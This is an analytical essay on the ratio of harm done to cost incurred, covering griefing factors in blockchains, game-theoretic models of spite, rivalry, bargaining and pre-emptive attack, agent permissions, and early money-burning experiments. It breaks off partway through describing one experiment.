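# Cheap actions that impose large costs on others: how the ratio of harm to cost shapes conflict among people, simulated agents and AI agents

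## How to measure the harm an action does against what it costs

Suppose a fisherman spends an hour damaging a neighbour's gear when he could have earned $20 by working. In that hour he can cut loose a marker buoy, which costs $20 to replace, or slash a net, which costs $600 to replace and keeps the neighbour ashore for four days, losing him another $400. Either action costs the fisherman $20, but cutting the buoy does $20 of harm and slashing the net does $1,000.

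The harm-to-cost ratio of an action is the loss it causes to others (*h*) divided by its cost to whoever takes it (*c*), or *r* = *h*/*c*. The buoy has a ratio of 1 and the net a ratio of 50. Economists, criminologists, blockchain designers and researchers who study AI systems all use some version of this number, partly because it seems natural to expect more conflict where the ratio is high, though whether people and programs behave that way has to be tested.

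*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines conflict broadly. Parties whose interests partly overlap and partly clash are in conflict whenever they reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for anyone else. The slashed net counts if the fisherman gained nothing from it, since both men would have been better off if he had left it alone. An overfished lake also counts, even though nobody meant to hurt anyone. This broad definition is useful here because much of the harm from cheap actions is a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

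### The griefing factor

The most precise definition of the ratio comes from blockchain design. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator. In a proof-of-stake blockchain, the people who run those computers, called validators, put down a deposit and earn rewards for signing the messages that keep the computers in agreement. "Griefing" is video-game slang for spoiling other people's play without benefiting oneself.

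Buterin (2018), in *Discouragement Attacks*, put the two together. A system has a griefing factor of *N* if an attacker can sacrifice $1 of their own money to cause $*N* of losses to the other participants. If the attacker can do harm for free, or at a profit, the factor is infinite. His example of the infinite case is a blockchain that divides a fixed pot of rewards among its validators. Somebody who controls just over half of them refuses to include the messages of all the rest. The victims' income drops to zero while the attacker's stays where it was, so the denominator is zero. Then the victims give up and leave, and the attacker collects the whole pot, nearly double the earlier income. (A different reward rule, in Buterin's simplified model, brings the factor for this kind of attack down to between 2 and 3.)

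George (2023), in *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors*, works a smaller example with two players, Alice and Bob. Each chooses between strategies A and B, and A never pays a player less than B does, so one would expect both to choose A. Alice can play B all the same. She then gives up $1 that she would have earned, and Bob fails to receive $2 that he would have earned. The calculation is

*r* = (Bob's payoff if Alice plays A − Bob's payoff if she plays B) / (Alice's payoff if she plays A − Alice's payoff if she plays B) = $2 / $1 = 2.

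If an action has several victims, the numerator is the sum of their losses. Both differences depend on a baseline, which is what would have happened otherwise. Alice's baseline is playing A, and the fisherman's is an hour of paid work. If he would otherwise have been watching television, the hour would have cost him less and his ratio would be higher than 50.

The measure does not depend on Alice's motive. George considers this its main attraction, because an analyst can compute it from the payoffs of the game without guessing what an attacker might want. Designers can also aim to keep the ratio small, so that only people with a strong outside reason will find an attack worthwhile. Suppose an outsider wants to harm Bob and Alice does not care either way. At a ratio of 2, the outsider must pay Alice at least 50 cents for every dollar Bob loses. At a ratio of 50, two cents is enough. Neither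 ratio by itself gives Alice a reason to attack, and game theory is needed to determine when the ratio affects a decision.

### What belongs in the cost

The money spent on an action is the easiest part of its cost to see, and often the smallest. The cost also includes effort and forgone earnings, such as Alice's missing dollar. Penalties and retaliation are uncertain, so they count as expected costs. The expected sanction is the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size, and expected retaliation is the probability that the victim retaliates multiplied by the size of the loss that would cause the actor.

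Suppose the harbour authority catches one in twenty people who slash nets and fines each of them $2,000. The expected fine is 0.05 × $2,000 = $100. This raises the fisherman's cost from $20 to $120 and lowers the ratio of harm to cost from 50 to about 8.

| What the fisherman expects | Cost | Harm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine and no revenge | $20 | $1,000 | 50 |
| 5% chance of a $2,000 fine | $120 | $1,000 | 8.3 |
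| 5% chance of the fine, and a 20% chance of losing $1,000 when the neighbour slashes his net in return | $320 | $1,000 | 3.1 |
| 25% chance of the fine, no revenge | $520 | $1,000 | 1.9 |

The neighbour's loss is the same in every row. Most of the fall in the ratio comes with the first few percentage points of risk, because the fisherman's cost was almost nothing to begin with.

The fisherman acts on his own estimate of the risk, which may be badly wrong. A fine can also take no more than a person has. A man with only $200 can lose at most $200 (leaving prison aside), so a 5% risk of a fine adds $10 to his expected costs and his ratio is still 33. The same act can therefore have quite different ratios for different people, and a published ratio means little unless the reader knows which costs it includes. Figures from laboratory experiments generally include only the fee that a participant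 pays to do the harm, while Buterin's include the rewards that the attacker loses under the blockchain's rules.

### What belongs in the harm

Harm is harder to add up. The most careful accounting is for online crime, which *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) sorts into four kinds of harm. Direct losses are the money that passes from victims to criminals. Response costs cover investigation, repair and replacement. Defence spending pays for prevention. Indirect costs are everything else, such as interrupted business, damaged reputations and a general loss of trust in online services. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues) also separates direct, indirect and defence costs.

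The ratio depends on which kinds of harm are counted. Lukosiute and colleagues leave indirect costs out of their estimate because these are difficult to measure. By that rule, the four lost days of fishing would not count, so the harm to the net's owner would be $600 and the ratio would be 30. Even with this narrower definition, their estimate of yearly worldwide damage from cybercrime is uncertain, at about $500 billion with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Earlier estimates ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. A ratio that uses such a figure for the harm could easily be several times too high or too low.

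About $100 billion of their total is extra spending on defence, and such precautions are hard to attribute to any single act. Suppose one slashed net frightens forty other fishermen into buying $25 padlocks for their sheds. The padlocks add $1,000 of harm, which doubles the ratio to 100. A second slashed net leads to no more padlock purchases, because everybody already has one. Dividing a year's total harm by its total cost therefore gives an average, which may be far from the ratio for one more act.

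Delay alone can also be a harm. George gives the example of the Lightning Network, which passes small Bitcoin payments along a chain of intermediaries. If the person at the far end stops responding, everyone along the chain has money locked up until a timer runs out. The griefing factor grows with the length of the chain because each additional intermediary is another victim, while not responding costs the person at the end no more than before.

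### Harm per dollar of cost and harm per dollar of gain

People often confuse the harm-to-cost ratio with the ratio of harm to what the harmer earns. A well-known figure for spam is of the second type. In *The Economics of Spam*, Reiley and Rao estimate that society loses $100 for every $1 of profit to a spammer. They call this an "externality ratio" and put it at three times that of car theft and at least 100 times that of pollution from cars. It measures how wasteful an activity is, but not how much harm each dollar spent on it does.

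The measures differ for a hypothetical spammer who spends $1,000 on a campaign, takes in $1,100 from sales and causes $10,000 of harm. His profit is $100, so the harm per dollar of gain is 100, as in Reiley and Rao's estimate. The harm per dollar of cost is only 10. The griefing factor is infinite because he makes a profit. Let *g* be the private gain, which is everything the harmer gets from the act except satisfaction in the harm. The griefing factor is then *h*/(*c* − *g*) if the cost exceeds the gain, and infinite otherwise. It equals *r* when there is no private gain, as with Alice.

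The two ratios can move in opposite directions. If the spammer's costs rise by $50, the harm per dollar of cost falls from 10 to about 9.5. But his profit halves, so the harm per dollar of gain doubles to 200. By that measure spam now looks worse, even though the spammer is closer to giving up. Once his costs pass $1,100, the campaign loses money, and he stops if profit is his only motive.

### What the ratio leaves out

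The most important thing the ratio of harm to cost leaves out is private gain. A thief may accept a poor ratio because he profits from the theft. The ratio also leaves out scale. Spending a cent to destroy 50 cents and spending $1 million to destroy $50 million both have a ratio of 50.

The most harm someone can do is roughly *r* times their budget, so a fisherman with $100 worth of time and a ratio of 50 can do about $5,000 of damage, or five nets. This is only an estimate because the ratio can change as the damage grows. By the third net, for example, there will probably be a guard on the quay, making further damage harder. Ratios also change with quantity in laboratory experiments. Casari (2005), in *On the Design of Peer Punishment Experiments*, points out that in an influential design by the economists Fehr and Gächter, the price of an additional unit of punishment rises fivefold between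 the first unit and the tenth.

The ratio also doesn't reflect why the harm happens or whether the victim deserved it. The fisherman may have slashed the net because its owner had been taking more than his share of the catch, or because he expected the owner to slash his. He may have acted out of spite, which means accepting a cost to make someone else worse off for its own sake, or he may have mistaken the net in the dark for an old one of his own. The ratio is 50 in every case. In the literature on punishment, Casari repeats a similar example from Ostrom and colleagues, in which damaging the boat of a man who has overused the fishery costs exactly as much as damaging anybody else's.

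### Other names for the ratio, and who sets it

Experimenters who study punishment use the "fine-to-fee ratio", the income a target loses divided by the fee the punisher pays. If paying $1 takes $4 from the target, the ratio is 4. Nikiforakis and Normann (2007), in *A comparative statics analysis of punishment in public-good experiments*, call this ratio "punishment effectiveness". Blockchain designers use a similar measure, the griefing factor, which differs in how it treats private gain, as the spammer example shows. A narrower measure in network security is the amplification factor of a denial-of-service attack, the volume of traffic that reaches the victim for each unit the attacker sends.

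In all of these fields, somebody chooses the ratio of harm to cost or the rules that determine it. Nikiforakis and Normann conclude that the punishment effectiveness an experimenter chooses greatly affects the results. In the Fehr and Gächter design, the ratio depends on the target's earnings. Four people each receive 20 units of money and decide how much to put into a common project, which pays every member 0.4 for each unit put in. They can then pay to punish one another, and each punishment point destroys a tenth of the target's earnings. Someone who keeps all 20 while the other three give everything earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, so the first point costs the punisher 1 and removes 4.4. Someone who gives everything while the others give nothing earns 8, so the first point removes 0.8. Punishment was therefore five and a half times as effective against the lone free rider as against the lone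 contributor. As Casari argues, this makes it hard to tell how much of the punishment of free riders came from anger and how much from price.

Blockchain designers try to limit this ratio. In *The Triangle of Harm*, Buterin (2019) writes that Casper, a protocol for the Ethereum blockchain, aims to cap the victims' harm relative to the attacker's cost for every category of attack. The cap cannot be below 1 when the system can't tell which party is at fault. Suppose a message from Alice to Bob arrives too late, which loses her $1 and him $2, and the system cannot tell whether Alice sent it late or Bob ignored it. If Alice did it on purpose, her griefing factor (the victim's loss divided by the attacker's) is 2, and if Bob did it on purpose, his is 1/2. The two factors are reciprocals whatever penalties the designer picks, so one of them must be at least 1.

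### AI agents, tools and permissions

For software that acts on its own, almost every part of the ratio is a design decision. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that edits files. Many tools work through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one piece of software will accept from another. A restaurant's booking system, for example, might accept requests to reserve a table or cancel a reservation. Each action that an agent's surroundings make available to it is called an affordance. A permission is the right to use a given tool on a given resource, which the system's owner grants to the agent's account or key.

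Prices and usage limits help determine the cost of an agent's action, and permissions cap the harm. Deleting a company's customer records may take the same request as deleting a scratch file, at the same fraction of a cent, but the agent can do it only if its key covers those records. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* calls for standards that let people authorise an agent for specific tasks without giving it broad access. Security engineers call this least privilege, and Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists it first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

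The ratio of harm to cost can be high even when an agent works properly and its owner isn't hostile. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later where to eat and cancel the rest. Doing this by phone would take a person hours. Doing it through a booking API costs almost nothing, but an empty table still loses the restaurant just as much money.

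## What game theory predicts when harm is cheap

The assistant that reserves every table in town does so because spare bookings are useful to its user. It would make the same bookings whether an empty table cost the restaurant $20 or $2,000. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, usually starts from agents like this, which pursue only their own payoff. The harm-to-cost ratio is irrelevant to their choices. It becomes relevant when an agent dislikes its rivals, wants to finish ahead of them, can drive them away, is bargaining with them or is afraid of them. Each of these motives gives a different rule for when cheap harm leads to conflict.

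### Selfish agents ignore the ratio

An agent that cares only about its own payoff takes a harmful action when its private gain exceeds the cost, or *g* > *c*. The harm *h* does not affect the decision. The fisherman in the earlier example gives up $20 of paid work to slash his neighbour's net, which keeps the neighbour ashore and lets him sell his own fish for a little more. He slashes the net if the higher price is worth $30 to him but not if it is worth $15, whether the neighbour loses $20 or $1,000.

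Two changes can lower the ratio equally but affect behaviour differently. Suppose a man gains $30 by slashing his neighbour's nets, at a cost of $20 to himself and $1,000 to the neighbour, a ratio of 50. An expected fine of $20 raises his cost to $40, which halves the ratio to 25 and stops him. Cheaper nets that cut the neighbour's loss to $500 also halve the ratio, which helps the neighbour but doesn't stop the slashing. The fine works because it raises the man's cost above his gain, and the comparison between the two is the core of the economist Gary Becker's model of crime.

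These predictions assume that people don't care about others' losses, but most people would pay something to avoid hurting a neighbour. If the fisherman counts each dollar of his neighbour's $1,000 loss as 5 cents of his own, slashing the net is like losing $50 on top of the $20 it costs him, so he does it only if he gains more than $70. A kind person is less willing to act when the same cost causes more harm, so a high ratio predicts less conflict.

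### Spite turns the ratio into a threshold

Spite has the reverse effect. An agent with a spite weight *s* counts each dollar that somebody else loses as a gain of *s* dollars. If there is no other gain, the agent goes ahead when

*s* × *h* > *c*, which is the same as *r* > 1/*s*.

A fisherman who would pay 5 cents to see his neighbour lose a dollar has a threshold of 1/0.05 = 20. He slashes the net, where the ratio of harm to cost is 50, but leaves the buoy, where it is 1. A fisherman who would pay only 1 cent has a threshold of 100 and leaves both alone. If the act also brings a private gain *g*, the condition becomes *h*/(*c* − *g*) > 1/*s*, so the griefing factor must exceed the threshold.

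The ratio predicts conflict most directly in this case. In a population whose members differ in spite, the share who do harm at a given ratio *r* is the share whose spite weight exceeds 1/*r*, so very mild dislike is enough when the ratio is high. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of people have a weight above 0.5, 5% above 0.05 and 20% above 0.01. Then 1% of people do harm at a ratio of 2, 5% at a ratio of 20 and 20% at a ratio of 100.

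George builds these thresholds into games in *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors*. Each player's threshold, *λ* = 1/*s*, is the lowest griefing factor at which that player is willing to hurt the others. He then asks how the Nash equilibria of a game change with these thresholds. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

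In one of his examples, three players each decide whether to cooperate. If all three cooperate, each earns 2. A player who refuses always earns 1, and a player who cooperates while someone else refuses earns 0. When everyone else is cooperating, a player who refuses loses 1 and makes the other two lose 2 each, so the griefing factor is 4. Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium only if every player's threshold is at least 4, which means a spite weight of at most 0.25. Everyone refusing is an equilibrium whatever the thresholds, because a player who switched to cooperating would lose 1 without changing the others' payoffs.

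A single player with a weight of 0.26 is enough to end the cooperation. George proves that this sharp cutoff is general. When no player randomises, the set of thresholds at which a given combination of choices is an equilibrium has flat boundaries. Crossing a boundary removes the equilibrium at once, so spite can rise gradually with no effect until a small further increase has a large one.

Spiteful players can also cause players who feel no spite to refuse. Suppose strangers play the three-player game and some fraction of the population is spiteful enough to refuse. A selfish player who cooperates earns 2 if both of the others cooperate and 0 otherwise, while refusing always earns 1. Cooperating is therefore better only if the chance that both others cooperate is at least one half, which requires about 71% of the population to be cooperators. If more than about 29% are spiteful, everyone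 else refuses too. Cooperation breaks down more easily in larger groups. In an eleven-player version with the same payoffs, one refusal takes 2 from each of the other ten players, so the griefing factor is 20 and a spite weight just above 0.05 is enough to break up the group.

George shows that if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, spite doesn't change a game's equilibria, whatever the threshold. When two people divide $100, each dollar one loses goes to the other, so a selfish player already takes as much as a spiteful one would. Spite adds to conflict where harm destroys value rather than transferring it. But George points out that the equilibrium of a fixed-total game may itself be an attack, even without spite.

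### Competing for rank

Some agents want to be ahead of their rivals more than they want to be well off. Suppose an agent cares about its lead, meaning its own payoff minus the average payoff of its *N* − 1 rivals. An action that costs the agent *c* and does a total of *h* in harm lowers its own payoff by *c* and the rivals' average by *h*/(*N* − 1). The lead grows when

*h*/(*N* − 1) > *c*, which is the same as *r* > *N* − 1.

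So this agent behaves as if it had a spite weight of 1/(*N* − 1). In a harbour with two fishermen, slashing the other's net improves a man's lead by $1,000 − $20 = $980. With eleven fishermen, it improves his lead over the average of the others by $100 − $20 = $80. With fifty-one he breaks even, and with more than that he loses ground to the average.

This rule can matter even when nobody feels competitive. If customers, employers or investors keep whoever did best and drop the rest, the survivors will tend to be those who hurt their rivals while losing little themselves. A training procedure that rewards programs for their rank would also tend to favor this behavior. Mark Schaffer studied this kind of selection in a 1988 paper, *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*. He calls a strategy stable if nobody can get ahead of the others by departing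 from it, even by accepting a loss.

*From Griefing to Stability in Blockchain Mining Economies* (Cheung, Leonardos and colleagues, 2021) connects this idea to the griefing factor. The paper studies proof-of-work mining, in which miners spend money on computing power and split a fixed reward in proportion to the power each supplies. It defines an individual griefing factor as one rival's loss divided by the loss of the miner who deviates. When all miners have the same costs, an allocation is stable in Schaffer's sense exactly when every individual griefing factor is below 1.

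In a numerical example of the model, five miners with equal costs compete for a reward of $100. At the Nash equilibrium, each spends $16, receives $20 and keeps $4. One miner then raises its spending to $20.

| | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of the miner who spends more | $4.00 | $3.81 | $0.19 |
| Profit of each of the other four | $4.00 | $3.05 | $0.95 |

Each rival loses five times as much as the miner who raised their spending, so the four rivals together lose 20 times as much, a total griefing factor of 20. A selfish miner would not do this, because it cuts their own profit from $4 to $3.81. A miner who wants to earn more than the others would, and so would the other four. Cheung and colleagues show that the only allocation safe from this kind of escalation has each miner spending *n*/(*n* − 1) times the equilibrium amount, where *n* is the number of miners. With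 five miners that is $20 each, so they spend $100 in total to win $100 and make no profit.

The ratio doesn't measure the size of the harm. In the same example, if the miner spends only one extra cent, the griefing factor is about 8,000, but the other four miners together lose only about one cent. Cheung and colleagues note that the factor in their model grows without limit as the deviation shrinks, and suggest combining it with the absolute loss. They also find that griefing stops mattering when each miner is a negligible part of the network, since no single miner can then change anyone else's income.

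People can be rivals without caring about being ahead for its own sake if the winner gets a prize. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, survey models in which each contestant receives either the winner's or the loser's prize, minus the cost of his actions. He can raise his probability of winning by working harder or by damaging a rival's work. They distinguish sabotage from nastiness because the saboteur expects a material benefit. In the notation used for the selfish agent, *g* is the increase in the saboteur's chance of winning multiplied by the difference between the prizes.

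In an illustrative contest, *N* equally good salespeople compete for a $1,000 bonus, and any of them can spend $20 worth of time to eliminate a chosen rival's chance of winning. The remaining salespeople then share that chance.

| Contestants | Victim's expected loss | Saboteur's gain | Gain to all the bystanders | Worth $20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $500 | $500 | $0 | yes |
| 5 | $200 | $50 | $150 | yes |
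| 10 | $100 | $11 | $89 | no |
| 20 | $50 | $3 | $47 | no |

In a contest of ten, most of the benefit from sabotaging one rival goes to the eight contestants who did nothing. *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000) reaches the same conclusion about lobbying, that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon because it also helps the saboteur's other rivals. This depends on having to sabotage rivals one at a time. If the same $20 ruined all nine rivals at once, the saboteur's chance of winning would rise from 10% to 100%, an expected gain of $900, and sabotage would be a bigger problem in large contests than in small ones.

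There is little evidence that people behave like this at work, because saboteurs rarely leave records. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention a Microsoft engineer who said that colleagues openly sabotaged one another under a system that ranked employees against their peers. They also cite a survey of Australian employees, who helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance. Laboratory experiments and studies of sport provide stronger evidence of sabotage.

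Chowdhury and Gürtler add that the strongest contestants suffer most of the sabotage. Contestants who expect sabotage put less effort into their own work, and the strongest of them may not enter at all. A count of attacks would not include that loss.

### Driving rivals out

Harming others can also become profitable later, if the victims leave and the attacker takes over what they were earning. In the 1890s, according to Chowdhury and Gürtler, the owner of the National Cash Register Company employed salesmen to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel their orders. The company paid these salesmen wages and their work produced no sales, but the customers still needed cash registers and could later buy them from the company.

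Buterin calls such a strategy a discouragement attack and works out when it is profitable for a validator on a proof-of-stake blockchain. The condition depends on three numbers. The first is the griefing factor, *F*, which measures the damage done before any validators leave. The second, *p*, is set by the blockchain's reward rule. It is the percentage by which each remaining validator's reward rises when the number of validators falls by 1%. The third, *k*, is the percentage fall in reward that makes 1% of validators leave, so it is higher when validators are more reluctant to quit.

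Suppose an attack cuts each victim's reward by 6%. Because the attacker holds half of the validators and *F* = 3, the attacker's own reward falls by a third as much, or 2%. Take *k* = 1 and *p* = 1, which means that the blockchain pays out a fixed total. Some victims then leave, and every 1% who leave raise everybody's reward by 1%. The departures stop when the reward is just enough to keep those who are still there. That happens after 3% have left, because the remaining victims are then down 6 − 3 = 3%, and a 3% fall makes 3% leave. The attacker lost 2% and recovers 3%, ending up 1% better off than before the attack.

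In general the departures give back a fraction *p*/(*k* + *p*) of the victims' original loss, to attacker and victims alike. The attacker lost 1/*F* of that amount. So the attack is profitable when

*p*/(*k* + *p*) > 1/*F*.

In the example, 1/2 is greater than 1/3. The condition is equivalent to *F* > 1 + *k*/*p*. With a fixed total payout and *k* = 1, any griefing factor above 2 is enough.

The reward rule makes a large difference. Here is the same attack with *F* = 3 and *k* = 1 under three of the rules that Buterin considers:

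| Reward rule | Validators who leave | Victims' final loss | Attacker's final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interest rate (*p* = 0) | 6% | 6% | loses 2% |
| Intermediate (*p* = 1/2) | 4% | 4% | breaks even |
| Fixed total payout (*p* = 1) | 3% | 3% | gains 1% |

This attacker is as selfish as the fisherman who ignored the ratio. The ratio matters here because the victims' losses make them leave, and the attacker gains when they do. When the ratio is high, the attacker loses less in driving out a given number of victims. The result holds only if victims are free to leave and newcomers don't replace them at the old reward. It also assumes that the attack is small and that the attacker cannot pick out the victims closest to quitting. If validators are very reluctant to leave, say *k* = 4, the attacker needs a griefing factor above 5 under the fixed total payout.

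A small attack of this kind has to continue, since the victims would return if it stopped. Buterin thinks a total attack is worse, because the attacker stops paying once every victim has left. The attacker can then also take over the blockchain at very little expense. He suggests slowing the rate at which validators can leave, which makes the attacker pay for longer and gives the others time to organise. He also proposes letting people sign up on the condition that enough others do so at the same time. He doesn't consider any of the defences perfect.

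### Bargaining under the threat of harm

In the cases so far, the harm has always happened. Harm that takes little to inflict is often more useful as a threat, and it then first affects the terms of a settlement.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when fighting is costly and they could agree on the likely result in advance. His model works for any two parties. Suppose Alice and Bob both want a prize of $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and the fight costs each $10. Fighting is therefore worth $50 − $10 = $40 to each. Any settlement that gives Alice between $40 and $60 is better for both than a fight. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Here it is $20 wide, which equals the total cost of the fight.

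Now suppose Alice can fight in a way that costs Bob $30 and still costs her $10, so the harm she does per dollar she spends rises from $1 to $3. Bob would now accept as little as $20, so Alice's share can be anywhere between $40 and $80. If they settle in the middle of that range, she gets $60 instead of $50. She gains the extra $10 because she could hurt Bob more, but no fight takes place, so counting fights would not reveal the effect.

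A threat works only if Bob believes it. Alice's threat is believable in this model because fighting is worth $40 to her and giving in is worth nothing. If the fisherman demands $500 not to slash his neighbour's net, his threat is less believable, because slashing the net would cost him $20 and gain him nothing. A selfish fisherman would not carry it out, so a harm-to-cost ratio of 50 gives him no bargaining power unless the neighbour thinks he is spiteful or concerned for his reputation.

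Fighting breaks out when one side doesn't know how much the other can bear. Suppose Alice can make one final demand, and she knows only that a fight would cost Bob either $10 or $30, with equal chance. She has two sensible options:

- She can demand $60. Bob gets $40, which is at least as good as fighting in either case, so he accepts.
- She can demand $80. If his cost is $30, he accepts the remaining $20. If his cost is $10, he prefers to fight.

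The second option gives Alice $80 half of the time and a fight the other half. The fight is worth $50 minus her cost of fighting, so on average the option is worth $65 minus half that cost. It beats a safe $60 only if her cost is below $10. At a cost of $4, the risky demand is worth $63, so she makes it and there is a 50% chance of a fight. At $16, it is worth $57, so she takes the $60. In this model, making harm cheap for the person who inflicts it does cause conflict.

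Bob could try to prevent the fight by telling Alice that his cost is only $10. But he would say the same if his cost were $30, because he would get $40 instead of $20 if Alice believed him. Fearon identifies this combination of private information and an incentive to misrepresent it as one of the main reasons rational states go to war.

The harm side of the ratio works differently. When the ratio doubles because the harm has doubled, that alone doesn't tell us whether there will be more fighting. Suppose Alice's methods become more destructive, so that Bob's possible costs rise from $10 or $30 to $30 or $50. The average harm has doubled, but Alice can now get $80 with certainty, since even the tougher Bob would accept $20. Demanding $100 would bring her only $75 on average, minus half her own cost of fighting, so she doesn't risk a fight. She was tempted before because the difference between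 the two possible Bobs was large compared with what she could safely get from either. If Bob's possible costs become $10 or $70 instead, the average harm has also doubled, but she can safely get only $60. Demanding $100 still brings her $75 minus half her cost, so she gambles whenever her cost is below $30.

A settlement can also fail when both sides know everything, if whoever attacks first has an advantage. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $100, whoever attacks first wins it all 70% of the time, and a fight costs each of them $10. Attacking first is then worth $60 to each of them, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both. If fighting cost each of them $25, attacking first would be worth only $45, and both would prefer an even split. In Fearon's analysis, peace requires the advantage of striking first to be smaller than the combined costs of fighting. When those costs are low, a fight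 can break out even if neither side feels hostile towards the other.

### Fear of being struck first

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), imagined an armed householder who comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But each may think the other is about to shoot, and each knows the other may be thinking the same, so either might fire pre-emptively out of fear.

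A simple illustrative model shows how the harm-to-cost ratio enters. Two fishermen can each slash the other's net. Striking first costs *c*. It averts the blow that would otherwise have come with chance *a*, because a man stuck ashore can't easily reach somebody else's net. If the blow comes, it does harm *h*. Striking first therefore saves, on average, *a* × (probability of being struck) × *h*, and it pays when

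probability of being struck > 1/(*a* × *r*).

With *r* = 50 and *a* = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1/25, or 4%. A fisherman who feels no spite and gains nothing from his neighbour's loss does best to slash the neighbour's net if he thinks there is more than a 4% chance that the neighbour will slash his. That threshold rises to 20% at a ratio of 10 and to 100% at a ratio of 2, where he would never strike.

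Low thresholds are dangerous because each person's fear of attack gives others more reason to attack first. Suppose 5% of fishermen are spiteful enough to slash a net at a ratio of 50, and nobody knows which ones. A peaceful fisherman then faces at least a 5% chance of attack, which is above the 4% threshold, so he strikes first. The other peaceful fishermen reason the same way, and the chance of being attacked rises from 5% to nearly 100%. The spite model alone would have predicted attacks from only 5% of fishermen. If only 3% were spiteful, peace could last, but a rumour that a few others were getting nervous might end it.

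The political scientist Robert Jervis examined the same problem between states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The steps a state takes to make itself safer often make others less safe, even if it has no aggressive plans. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when other states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. In the model, better defences raise the threshold by lowering *h* or raising the cost of an attack, and clearly defensive preparations lower the probability that a neighbour assigns to being struck.

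The crucial assumption is that striking first protects the striker. If a slashed net does not keep the neighbour away, *a* is zero and fear gives no reason to attack, whatever the ratio of harm to cost. So the kind of harm matters as well as how easy it is to inflict. Destroying someone's means of attack is a plausible response to fear, but ruining their reputation or running up their costs usually leaves them able to hit back. Experimenters have tried to separate fear from spite in the laboratory.

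### When retaliation keeps the peace

The expected costs in the fisherman's table included retaliation, and a 20% chance of losing a $1,000 net considerably lowered his ratio of harm to cost. Retaliation lowers the ratio especially sharply when the victim does similar harm in return, because the cost of retaliation then grows with the harm done to the victim.

Suppose the victim does the same harm *h* in return with probability *q*. The attacker's expected cost is *c* + *q* × *h*, and the effective ratio is

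*h*/(*c* + *q* × *h*) = *r*/(1 + *q* × *r*).

The effective ratio is always below 1/*q*, however large *r* is. With *q* = 0.2, a ratio of 50 becomes about 4.5 and a ratio of 1,000 becomes just under 5. A spiteful agent attacks only if the effective ratio is above 1/*s*, so it never attacks if its spite weight *s* is below *q*. A 20% chance of retaliation therefore deters anyone who would pay at most 20 cents to make a neighbour lose a dollar.

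Greater harm can also make selfish agents less likely to attack, because they might suffer the same harm themselves. Suppose slashing a net would gain the fisherman $150. If it does $200 of harm, his expected cost is $20 + 0.2 × $200 = $60, and he goes ahead. If it does $1,000 of harm, his expected cost is $220, and he doesn't. An environment full of cheap, destructive actions can therefore be peaceful.

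The threat of retaliation can also deter attacks made out of fear, if the victim is still able to respond after a first strike. In the model of fear, suppose victims who can still act retaliate 80% of the time. A fisherman who strikes first now pays $20 and has a 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% chance of losing his own net, for an expected cost of $420. Waiting is better unless he thinks the chance of being attacked is above 42%.

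| Ratio of harm to cost | Fear threshold when an attack does not provoke the victim | Fear threshold when provoked victims retaliate 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 50% |
| 50 | 4% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | about 40% |

The threshold falls towards zero as the ratio of harm to cost rises if there is no provocation, but it never drops below 40% if there is. If the first strike disabled the victim nine times in ten, however, the chance of retaliation would be only 8%, and the threshold at a ratio of 50 would be 10%.

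These calculations assume the victim is willing to retaliate. Slashing a net in return costs him $20 and doesn't repair his own, so a selfish victim who never expected to see the attacker again wouldn't do it. When people meet repeatedly, retaliating is worth the $20 if a reputation for hitting back has more than a 2% chance of saving him another $1,000 loss. Anger may also lead victims to retaliate without any calculation.

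The victim also has to know who did it, so anonymity removes most of the protection, even among people who are willing to retaliate. If the victim identifies the attacker one time in fifty and then retaliates half the time, *q* is 1%, the cap rises to 100, and an action with a ratio of 50 still has an effective ratio of 33.

Being quick to retaliate causes harm when people make mistakes. Suppose a fisherman tears a neighbour's net by accident, the neighbour takes it for an attack, and each torn net leads to another with probability *q*. The expected number of torn nets is 1/(1 − *q*). At *q* = 0.2 that is 1.25, so the average accident costs $1,250. At *q* = 0.9 retaliation holds the effective ratio of a deliberate attack to about 1.1, but an accident and the feud that follows destroy ten nets on average.

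## Experiments in which people can harm each other without provocation

These models depend on quantities that have to be measured, such as how many people are spiteful and how strongly people expect others to attack them. Since the late 1990s, economists have tried to measure these by giving strangers money and letting them destroy one another's. Participants don't get to keep the money they destroy, so a selfish participant has no reason to destroy any. Because the experimenter sets the price of destruction, these games test fairly directly whether people do more harm when the harm-to-cost ratio is higher.

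### Paying to burn other people's money

The first "money-burning" game comes from Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?* They ran it with 116 people, mostly students, at the University of Warwick. Four participants at a time sat at computers behind screens and went through these steps:

1. For ten rounds, each player received 100 units of play money and could bet any part of it. One bet in three won, and a winning bet returned the stake plus twice its amount.
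2. Two of the four, picked by the alphabetical order of their surnames, got 130 units a round instead of 100, and then a gift of 500. Everyone could see this on their screens. The favoured players now had about £11 on average, and the other two about £6.
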